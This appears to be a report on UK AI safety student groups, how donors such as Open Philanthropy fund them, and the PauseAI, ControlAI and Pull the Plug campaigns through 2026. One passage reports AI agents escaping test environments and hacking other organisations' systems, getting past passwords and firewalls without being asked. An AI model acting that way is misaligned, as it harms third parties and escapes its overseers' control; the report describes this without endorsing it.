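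Jacob Coxon's resignation supports both sides of the debate about working at AI companies. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he announced on 9 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and that public attention to the danger surged. People listened to him partly because he had worked there, but he had decided he could do no more good by staying. A new graduate would find it harder to follow his example, since a company that worries about leaks will probably share its most alarming findings only with senior staff.

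If a student refuses a job at an AI company on moral grounds, the company can usually hire another of its many applicants, so the refusal barely slows the AI race. For the same reason, a student who accepts adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's. The critics' case is therefore stronger as a complaint about the whole system of courses and fellowships that treats a job at an AI company as a prize than as advice to one person.

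It is unclear how well that complaint fits the British programmes. None of the 27 people on ERA's list works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which suggests that many fellows go elsewhere. But the list covers people who work on reducing AI risk, so it might leave out fellows who joined a company to do something else. ARBOx's short list of employers includes Anthropic. ERA and ARBOx could settle the question by publishing how many of their alumni work for frontier developers, and whether they work on safety or on making the models more capable.

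Students who side with the critics can work elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, independent evaluators, think tanks and universities all employ people from these programmes. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* urges people in AI safety to look beyond the leading developers, and to give some weight to the harm AI does now as well as to future catastrophe. One ERA fellow, a former co-president of UCL's effective altruism society, spent his summer in Cambridge on research that the companies would be unlikely to fund. He studied the campaigns against genetically modified crops to judge whether protesters could slow AI down.

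## Who funds and advises the groups

Most of these courses and programmes are free or nearly free for students because donors fund them. Where a British group's finances are public, the donor is nearly always Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its grants pay for salaries, offices and retreats at the larger groups. Volunteers run most of the smaller groups, using free rooms and very little money.

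### The donors

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff investigate and recommend grants, which a donor, usually Good Ventures, then pays.

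Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and that they have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. It is also trying to attract other donors. They gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025, with six weeks of the year left. Good Ventures lists the main grants for Oxford and London on its website, so the couple presumably funded them.

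Coefficient Giving chooses causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little other donors already give, and how much additional money could achieve. For some causes, it can then compare grants by their results. For example, the list that includes CAISH's grant also includes $879,136 for a trial in Ethiopia of a treatment for trachoma, the eye disease in Hassan's comparison with guide dogs. Researchers can measure the results of that trial by counting infections, but they have no similar way to measure whether a Cambridge reading group has helped prevent a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving considers formal calculations less useful for goals this hard to measure and relies more on its staff's judgement, so a few people's opinions about AI strongly influence which groups get money.

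### What Cambridge receives

Open Philanthropy funded CAISH under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which covers efforts to get more people working on the largest dangers to humanity. It first announced a grant of £164,884 (about $209,765) for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, salaries and other expenses. It gave no date, but neighbouring entries in its list are from October 2024.

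Open Philanthropy changed the amount of its grant to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in May 2025, and the new figures do not match each other. Its *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* page lists £298,384 and $589,903. At the exchange rate of the first announcement, £298,384 is only about $380,000, while $589,903 is almost exactly £463,268, the sum of the old and new amounts in pounds. Open Philanthropy probably made a second award of £298,384, then updated the dollar figure to the total and the pound figure to the second award alone.

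If so, CAISH has received about £463,000. Three staff on £50,000 each would cost £150,000 a year before pensions and employer's taxes. The first award would have covered that for about a year, and the two together for about three years, with almost nothing left for events. Open Philanthropy has not published how long it expected the money to last.

Meridian, whose office CAISH shares with more than 100 other people, has its own grant. Good Ventures' *Meridian* records £717,807 over three years, or about £239,000 a year, awarded in September 2024 for Meridian's office, staff, events and programmes. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this work, CAISH could lose its salary funding and its office space at about the same time.

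CAISH is unusually well funded for a group with a student society attached. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a $1,170,000 grant in October 2024 for the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, two of the best-known in the world. An equal split would give each $585,000, slightly less than the dollar figure for CAISH.

### What Oxford and London receive

Oxford's students have received much less. Open Philanthropy gave £10,540 to support OAISI's predecessor, OxAI Safety Hub. The grant went to an individual, possibly because the group was part of another society and had no bank account of its own.

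Good Ventures lists two later grants to OAISI, totalling £23,575, for access to a shared office in Oxford. The office access explains the catered lunches and gym mentioned in OAISI's advertisement for its first employee. The advertised salary was £30,000 to £40,000 a year, more than the two grants combined, and its source is not publicly known.

Open Philanthropy gave $5,423,018 to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme that is easy to confuse with the student group OAISI. That is almost 180 times what OAISI received for its office. Open Philanthropy also gave the university about $9 million for work on malaria vaccines.

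Funding for student groups in London goes through Arcadia Impact. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the charity, then called London EA Hub, $445,000 for a coworking space and the effective altruism groups at LSE, King's, Imperial and UCL. A little over 200 people applied to the groups' reading groups in roughly the first year. That would be more than $2,000 per applicant, although the coworking space must have taken a good part of the grant.

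A year later, Open Philanthropy gave another £318,410 for the same four universities and the workspace, this time describing the groups as "effective altruism and AI safety groups". The next grant, which Good Ventures recorded in October 2024, was nearly four times as large. It covered the workspace, the effective altruism groups and several AI safety projects, including Safe AI London, which has since gone dormant, and the research programme LASR Labs.

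Arcadia's accounts may eventually show how much of this money went to students, but in February 2026 the charity did not yet have to file any, and the Charity Commission still listed it as recently registered. For now, Open Philanthropy's published grants are the best evidence.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxAI Safety Hub | Probably 2022 | £10,540 | Starting the Oxford group |
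| AI Safety Hub | September 2022 | $203,959 | Start-up costs and contractors |
| AI Safety Hub | After September 2022 | £37,359 | Matching students with research mentors |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism | Not known | £21,200 | Supervised student research |
| Arcadia Impact (as London EA Hub) | November 2022 | $445,000 | Groups at four universities, coworking space |
| Arcadia Impact | November 2023 | £318,410 | Groups at four universities, coworking space |
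| Meridian | September 2024 | £717,807 | Three years of office, staff and events |
| Arcadia Impact | October 2024 | £1,256,600 | Workspace, student groups, AI safety projects |
| CAISH | Probably late 2024, updated May 2025 | Probably £463,268 | Staff, events, programmes and retreats |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |
| OAISI | Updated September 2025 | £23,575 | Access to a shared office |

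Student research projects cost much less to fund than offices. AI Safety Hub, which ran the scheme that became LASR Labs, began with two grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* records the later grant, which was for pairing students with mentors. Open Philanthropy also funded a similar programme in Cambridge, and these last two grants together came to less than £60,000. The grant recorded in its *London Initiative for Safe AI* was more than 20 times as large, but it supports an entire research centre.

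### A funded hub and a volunteer group

No published grants are known for the groups at Bristol, Cardiff, Durham, Edinburgh, Nottingham or St Andrews. Some may have received small sums for expenses, which funders often do not announce individually.

Students' unions and universities help the groups mostly by providing free rooms. A group that meets weekly for eight weeks would otherwise have to hire a room in an expensive city, and a university department can lend one at almost no cost. It is not publicly known how much cash any British AI safety group receives from its union.

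Food is usually the largest remaining expense. A group of ten with $500 (about £370) can spend just under £5 a person at each of eight weekly meetings, which is enough for pizza. CAISH offered its programme manager at least £50,000 a year, about 135 times that group's food budget for the term.

Volunteers can use BlueDot's free curriculum to teach much the same introductory material as paid staff. Funding makes more difference after the introductory stage, when it pays for programmes such as MARS and for someone to answer emails during exams. A volunteer with finals in May will probably stop organising in April, but a volunteer committee doesn't depend on a large grant that it could lose.

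### Kairos and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Until 2025, student organisers could apply directly to Open Philanthropy through its University Organizer Fellowship, which could pay for their time as well as their group's expenses. In July that year, Open Philanthropy closed the programme and handed most of the funding of AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for the field. It said it still considered student groups "extremely impactful" but preferred to leave small grants to other organisations, and that Kairos could give organisers more active support.

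Kairos created the Pathfinder Fellowship, which combines this funding with its existing mentoring scheme. Kairos says that scheme had helped organisers at more than 35 universities by having an experienced organiser comment on their plans over at least three weeks. It also reports that Pathfinder's first round, in autumn 2025, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. It is not publicly known how many were British. Kairos was still inviting applications in July 2026.

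Organisers apply for funding with a form that *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '25!* estimates will take about an hour. Successful applicants receive $500 to start their group, then draw up a longer-term budget with their mentor. If the group is not a legal entity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, holds the money and gives the organiser a payment card with a spending limit, so the organiser doesn't have to receive the grant in a personal bank account and explain it to the tax office. Open Philanthropy very probably supplied the money, although neither it nor Kairos said so when they announced the change.

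Kairos offers Pathfinder stipends only to some graduate organisers. Other fellows get expenses, regular calls with their mentor, workshops and a collection of dozens of articles on running a group. Mentors can also give career advice, and *Pathfinder Fellowship* lists METR, MATS and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, among the places where they work. Experienced organisers who don't want mentoring can apply for money alone, for instance to run a hackathon.

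In return, Kairos asks for a budget and some of the organiser's time. The group must focus on AI safety or AI policy, but Kairos does not appear to require a particular syllabus. Organisers of effective altruism groups have to apply instead to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's local and student groups. CEA pays group expenses and has its own mentoring scheme. A student who wants to discuss both AI and malaria in the same society would therefore go to CEA.

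### Few donors, and the collapse of FTX

Students had more funders to choose from in early 2022. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism movement grow, accepted applications from university groups and approved just under 85 per cent of them. That August it stopped taking most such applications and referred organisers to CEA or to Open Philanthropy, which was approving about 68 per cent at the time.

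The EA Infrastructure Fund was short of staff and thought student groups deserved a funder with more time to think about them. It also admitted that concentrating decisions at Open Philanthropy had drawbacks, including "a higher correlation of errors". When several funders judge applications separately, a good group that one wrongly rejects may still get money from another, which can't happen with a single funder. Applicants might also feel that more was at stake, since Open Philanthropy made many other decisions that could affect them.

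Three months later the movement lost its other very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried had promised much of the fortune he made from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, to effective altruist causes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The staff of his charitable fund resigned, and many organisations never received the grants it had promised them. Effective Ventures, the charity that CEA then belonged to, later agreed to return almost $27 million to FTX's creditors.

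No British AI safety group is known to have closed because of the collapse. The direct damage was probably small, because the groups in Oxford and London already had Open Philanthropy's support, though London's first grant dates from the month of the bankruptcy. In the longer term, groups turned down by Open Philanthropy probably had fewer other funders to apply to. The scandal also gave organisers another reason to distance themselves from effective altruism.

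Open Philanthropy has spread the decisions among more people by passing small grants to Kairos and CEA. This should reduce the danger of a single mistaken judgement, but it would not protect the groups if Moskovitz and Tuna lost their money or their interest in AI.

### The charge that donors shaped the debate

Journalists began to examine the political effects of this money in 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows belonged to a network that urged policymakers to focus on long-term risks. Bordelon warned that this focus could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early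 investor.

British policy changed quickly in the same year. In March the government published a white paper on AI that described existential risk as high impact but low probability, and in November it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed "fringe ideologies" that would have "languished in obscurity" without money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The timing is weak evidence for this, because ministers had other reasons to pay attention. Millions of people had just tried ChatGPT, and Hinton left Google that spring to warn about AI.

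AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the harm that automated systems do now, but it also takes long-term risks seriously. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it objects that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. Writing in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described a community that sustains itself by recruiting people and producing research, and whose members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. On their account, money matters because it keeps this process going, whether or not donors ask for particular conclusions.

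The charge also comes from people who want less regulation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States (Fortune, 2025). But the two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants, including their politics, press and recent economic growth. Sacks also has close ties to technology investors, who would gain from lighter rules.

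Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. Coefficient Giving also argues more broadly that the market will spend too little on safety, because AI companies are rewarded immediately for making more capable systems while other people bear much of the risk. It thinks donors should make up the difference, and it deliberately looks for causes that other donors neglect. A funder that does this will often be the largest in its field, at least at first, and the remedy would be for other donors to join it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the size of the grants is suspicious in itself, but the critics are still right that one couple's priorities have had unusual influence over which worries about AI have paid staff working on them.

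### Influence over what students learn

There is no published evidence that Open Philanthropy has told a British student group what to teach or punished one for inviting a critic. Its grant announcements list purposes such as salaries and retreats, and do not mention reading lists. The grant agreements are not public, so they could contain undisclosed conditions.

A funder can affect what students learn by choosing what to pay for, without giving instructions. In the United States, Open Philanthropy did this openly by inviting proposals for university courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking. It gave Michael Specter $62,000 to update and teach two courses related to existential risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Whatever Specter said in class, the grant made his students more likely to spend a term on that subject than on, for example, the use of algorithms in welfare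 offices.

The same probably applies to British student societies. There is no known programme like Pathfinder for students who want to start a group about facial recognition or AI's effect on wages, although Kairos might accept some of them as AI policy groups. Without such support, students could still use a free room and write their own syllabus, but they would start without a mentor, a budget or a network of people in paid jobs.

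Grants may also affect how groups judge their own success. Capacity building aims to bring people into the field, and in a 2025 job advert CAISH wrote that its new programme manager would create "talent pipelines" and help people move from interest in AI safety to work on it. A debate that left half the audience unconvinced could be excellent education but would look poor in a report on how many people had changed careers. CAISH's staff may well believe in this aim for their own reasons, so the advert does not show whether the funder influenced them.

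Between 2022 and 2024, Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its London grants went from listing only effective altruism groups to including several AI safety projects. The funder may have led Arcadia in that direction. But ChatGPT was released in the same month as the first grant, and Arcadia may have been responding to the interest that followed.

There are two good reasons to doubt that donors created the students' concern. Students in Oxford started their group in January 2022, before Open Philanthropy funded it, and volunteers elsewhere run similar courses with no known grant. But at least some of those courses use BlueDot's material, so a donor who influenced BlueDot could influence those groups without funding them.

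Money also matters more as students get closer to a career. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where several former ERA fellows have worked, says in its statement *Conflict of interest* that most of its funding to date came from Open Philanthropy. A student can therefore take a course at CAISH, do a research placement at LISA's office and find a first job at GovAI, all in organisations that Open Philanthropy has supported. Students who want such a career have a reason to keep quiet about Open Philanthropy's mistakes, even if its staff would welcome the criticism.

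GovAI requires its staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. Those with a strong conflict must also refrain from giving opinions that could bias the decision. The rules apply to the chair of its advisory board, Allan Dafoe, who also works at Google DeepMind. The student groups could adopt something similar and publish their donors, the amounts and any conditions on a single page. Students could then see who paid for a group's rooms, facilitators and food when deciding whether to trust its reading list.

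## Protest and lobbying

Students who want a halt to frontier AI development mostly campaign through national organisations rather than university societies. PauseAI UK holds protests and lobbies for a pause. ControlAI lobbies parliamentarians for a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Pull the Plug, the newest of the three, wants the public to have more control over AI and worries at least as much about jobs, art and the environment as about extinction.

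### PauseAI UK from 2023 to early 2026

The British protests began in May 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Foot reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that Alistair Stewart organised the first one, and that the only other person there was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. According to a PauseAI UK appeal for donations, by mid-2026 Miller was combining the job with a doctorate at Oxford and had more than four years' experience in technical AI safety.

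That October, PauseAI, the international movement that the British group belongs to, held protests around the world on a single day. It called another protest for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the government was hosting its AI Safety Summit, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023).

The British protests stayed small for two years. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), Miller writes that when he began to spend most of his time on the group, in about spring 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people and he ran it more or less alone. In June it brought around 60 volunteers from several countries to London for training in organising and public speaking. A protest that summer still attracted only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

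Over the next few months the group mainly lobbied politicians. In August it published an open letter in which 63 of them accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could easily have had other reasons.

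In October PauseAI UK showed a documentary in Parliament about a proposed Californian AI law. Miller wrote that this had helped to inform MPs and peers, and told a commenter that he believed two MPs, one peer and four or five staff had come. The group had more success in December with a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a subject without voting on a law. It had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that the group had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The group's ideas for the bill included a way to notify the AI Security Institute of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, a proposal that seemed much more topical by the end of the summer.

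On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. The day ended with an assembly where small groups discussed their fears about AI.

Estimates of the crowd's size vary widely. Transformer reports about 300 people at the peak, and a count by Pull the Plug of 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by a volunteer who was there, describes "thousands" of marchers, which no other account supports. Miller considers even 300 highly uncertain, because the crowd became too big for anyone to see all at once. He also thinks the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so PauseAI's own contingent was perhaps a little over 150.

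### The events of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An agent may try to get round a password or firewall that blocks its goal, even though nobody asked it to. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) directed readers to an explanation of how agents had come to hack systems "without any input from humans". The break-ins fell far short of the catastrophe that campaigners fear, but they gave the public a real example of an AI system doing something harmful that its makers had not intended, which the campaign had lacked.

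Then Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. On 8 September, US time, he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two of Anthropic's research leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, soon backed him, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's estimate of the risk made a separate headline, and Marks said that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

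Critics repeated the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain, because he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports this, and that his post had over 115 million views by the next day. His reply deals well with the suspicion about his own motives, but it doesn't show whether he is right about the danger. Axios called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", although it thought readers should take them seriously.

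Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. Miller told him that the group had grown steadily for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street the following week, probably on Tuesday 15 September. Foot gives that date and quotes an interview from the protest, whereas IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) gives Wednesday 16 September.

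PauseAI then held a rally on 21 November. Around 1,000 people attended, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short article on the website Auton AI News. That figure may well be the organisers' own, since no independent count is known and Mills also repeats PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London.

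| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind's London office | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | March through King's Cross | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street | Not known | Foot |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | Mills |
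| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines | Hundreds | Mills |

In early 2026 Miller estimated that attendance at the group's protests was doubling about every seven months, though he did not want anyone to take the exact figure seriously. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have grown to roughly 700 by 21 November. A crowd of 1,000 at the rally would be ahead of that trend, but if 20,000 new supporters signed up in September, at most one in 20 of them came.

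### Laiba Rehman

Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who had put her degree on hold, helped organise a protest after Coxon's resignation. She told her story to Huck in October 2026 for *The people fighting back against an AI future*. After losing her religious faith, she became preoccupied with the thought that she and everyone she loved had only one life. Longer lives seemed to her the answer, so she took up biology in addition to her astrophysics course. The more she learned about AI, the more convinced she became that it could kill everyone long before she grew old.

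Rehman had wanted to become a professor of astrophysics, but now writes about AI safety and volunteers for PauseAI, handing out leaflets, organising media campaigns and giving public talks. She also helped to organise an emergency protest, presumably the one at Downing Street. She sees potential in AI and thinks there is still time to change course, but says she cries about the work a few times a week.

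Rehman's decision depends heavily on when the danger might arrive. She believes extinction could come within two years, much less than the decade in Hubinger's estimate. If she is right, a degree that takes longer than two years is of little use, but if the danger is 15 years away, a doctorate might help her do more about it. Pausing a degree is easier to reverse than dropping out, although universities usually limit how long a student can stay away. It is not known how many other British students have done the same.

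### Local groups and student marchers

PauseAI UK has local groups rather than a network of student societies. The groups are named after cities or regions. None is known to have registered with a students' union, but some started on university premises.

The Oxford group held its launch on 13 November 2025 in the bar of Reuben College, where Miller is a student. The university's OxTalks page listed his talk as *Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (2025). That title was much blunter than the publicity of most field-building groups, some of which avoid the word "extinction" altogether. PauseAI Oxford's booking page lists 42 attendees. A second evening followed a fortnight later, listed on OxTalks as *How to Pause AI Development* (2025), about what PauseAI does and how people could help.

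The Oxford group has since moved closer to Pull the Plug. At one joint event, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI Oxford x Pull the Plug*, the speaker discussed the danger of large companies automating most jobs and the good that AI could do in areas such as humanitarian aid. The groups also advertised a small meeting for people who wanted to set up a joint Oxford chapter. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* describes it as "run by locals" and refers to taking action in Oxfordshire, so the chapter seems to be for the whole area rather than for the university.

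PauseAI Leicester held its launch in a university lecture theatre. It invited both sceptics and supporters to a talk on existential risk, followed by a debate and pizza, and lists 66 attendees. Only the best-attended of the Oxford AI safety talks in 2022 drew more people. The organisers call themselves "Leicester based volunteers", and it is unclear how many are students.

Other branches have less to do with universities. PauseAI West of England held its launch at a community centre in Bristol and stressed that the event was not just for "techy people". The Manchester branch advertised a discussion with effective altruists about whether political action reduces AI risk. The event's booking page, *PauseAI x EA*, lists one attendee.

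Nobody has published a count of student marchers. An Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote that young people had organised the February march, and Mad Youth Organise was one of the groups involved. But the marchers Transformer spoke to included a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence. Many of them worried more about creative work or the water that data centres use than about extinction. Marchers' ages would also be weak evidence of how many were students, since most young adults in Britain are not at university.

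Pull the Plug's form for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, asked people to choose a bloc to march with. The options included student, climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union blocs. People could also offer to run an event with Pull the Plug at their university. It is not known how many people chose the student bloc or offered to run an event, or whether any university events followed. Pull the Plug could probably use the responses to publish a rough figure for student involvement.

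### What the campaigns want

PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups, wants a temporary pause on developing the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place. An international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful models. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, which would give poorer countries a way to demand a share of the benefits and democracies a way to resist an authoritarian government's plans. PauseAI UK thinks such an agreement would be enforceable because few companies can make the advanced chips that frontier models need, so governments could track the chips. It leaves detailed treaty drafting to others.

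The group also campaigns for smaller measures, because a global treaty is a lot to ask of a British MP. In early 2026 it began campaigning for a law to make developers liable for harm their AI enables. It considered this the most useful legislation that Britain could realistically pass soon.

ControlAI asks governments to prohibit superintelligence and lobbies politicians individually. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office, since November 2024. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists over 125 British lawmakers as supporters of the campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. ControlAI also works with journalists and video-makers, and helps members of the public write to their representatives. Students can easily take part by emailing an MP, which takes a few minutes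 and doesn't require a society or committee.

The two demands overlap but would restrict different things. PauseAI's demand would halt the next generation of frontier models, whereas a ban on superintelligence could in principle let companies keep improving their models up to some limit. Legislators would have to define that limit before anyone had built a system beyond it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, combines the two positions in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which cites a ControlAI-backed call for a ban and argues that Britain should lead a pause on the most advanced models.

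Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. It calls for citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and agree on recommendations, to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. Climate and economic campaigns have often called for such assemblies, usually with little success.

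Pull The Plug says its name refers to technology companies' "undemocratic control" of AI rather than to AI itself. It objects to the use of copyrighted work to train models, to surveillance and misinformation, and to the spread of data centres. Its December march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The group's *Let People Control AI* advertised pay-what-you-can buses to London, which would have helped students from other cities, and a public assembly afterwards.

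| | PauseAI UK | ControlAI | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | An international pause on the most powerful AI | A ban on superintelligence | Regulation and binding citizens' assemblies |
| Main worry | Extinction, with other risks from future AI | Extinction | Jobs, creative work, democracy, surveillance, the environment |
| Methods | Protests, local groups, lobbying | Briefings, emails to representatives, media work | Marches, assemblies, local groups |
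| Ways for students to take part | Local groups, some of which have met in university buildings | Writing to representatives | Student bloc, university events |
| Known funding | PauseAI Global until mid-2026, then donations | No donor named on its home page | Public donations; total not known |

The alliance between PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug is useful to both, because people who worry about AI's present harms have often opposed those who worry about extinction. But it could also blur the message. PauseAI UK regards job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" to the subject of extinction, and it relies on its name to keep the main demand clear. People who protest mainly about present harms, such as illustrators who object to AI's use of their pictures, might dislike having their cause treated as a stepping stone.

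### How the campaigns pay for their work

PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026, including staff. PauseAI Global had paid all its expenses until then but could continue only until the end of June, after which PauseAI UK had to raise its own money. Around the middle of the year, PauseAI UK reported that it had enough for about three months of minimum spending. It had raised around £13,000 from individual donors in two months, a rate of £78,000 a year. CAISH's grants from Open Philanthropy, which probably came to £463,000, would have covered PauseAI UK's costs for more than four years.

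PauseAI UK is not a registered charity, because it engages in political activity. It allows donors to remain anonymous to the public, as long as its board knows who they are. Donors of more than £10,000 must tell the board where the money comes from and whether they have large financial interests in AI. Some donors have understandable reasons for anonymity, such as a job at an AI company that might retaliate. But outsiders have to trust four board members, including Miller, to spot a donor who wants to harm a competitor or move a share price. It is not known whether the surge of supporters in September brought in much money.

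Pull the Plug collects donations through a crowdfunding website. ControlAI uses its home page to ask people to support the campaign by contacting their representatives, and does not name a funder there. Its briefings for hundreds of lawmakers in four countries presumably cost much more than PauseAI UK spends.

### What the government has said

British ministers have consistently rejected a halt. In January 2026 a junior technology minister, Liz Lloyd, dismissed a call in the House of Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports her argument that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI. In April the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, called a pause "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business'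 *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

Kendall also warned that a pause would let other nations exploit the technology at Britain's expense. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* replies that nobody is asking Britain to stop alone, and that an international pause would not affect narrow systems such as medical diagnosis tools. This answers the objection as Kendall put it, but campaigners still have the harder job of explaining how Britain would persuade the United States and China to join.

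The MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a global ban. Sobel argued in an article for PoliticsHome that nobody would control such a system once it existed, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to support the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security. Coxon announced his resignation the same day.

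Ministers then changed their tone. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that AI was not among Burnham's priorities before he became prime minister. On 9 September he acknowledged the risks and pointed out that he had given the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On the day of the Downing Street protest, his deputy, Louise Haigh, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries.

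MPs went further than ministers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited Coxon to give evidence and called the AI Security Institute to appear on 13 October. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, asked him what the authorities could do if a company ignored safety warnings and released a dangerous model. He said he did not think Britain had the safeguards to stop it, that voluntary self-regulation was unlikely to last, and that the United States and China would ultimately have to agree on rules.

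Very little of this can be credited to the marches. Burnham had promoted Narayan before the protesters reached Downing Street, and Byrne's letter to the AI Security Institute cited Coxon and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the statements endorses a pause.

### The case for and against protest

Campaigners and field-builders mostly agree about the danger, but they disagree about what best reduces the risk and whether protest makes field-building harder. Some people do both kinds of work. Miller researches technical safety, and another member of PauseAI UK's board works on alignment at Arcadia Impact.

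Hubinger gave campaigners one of their best arguments for a pause when he wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. If he is right, researchers may well need the extra time a pause would give them.

Field-builders can reply that somebody has to use the time a pause would provide. PauseAI's own proposal would allow more powerful systems once developers can build them safely, and only research can establish when that is. Inspectors would also need reliable ways to check that nobody was breaking the agreement. The movement as a whole has good reason to want both a pause and research, because a pause would only postpone the problem if nobody worked on it, and researchers may otherwise run out of time, but this doesn't settle which a student with five free hours a week should choose.

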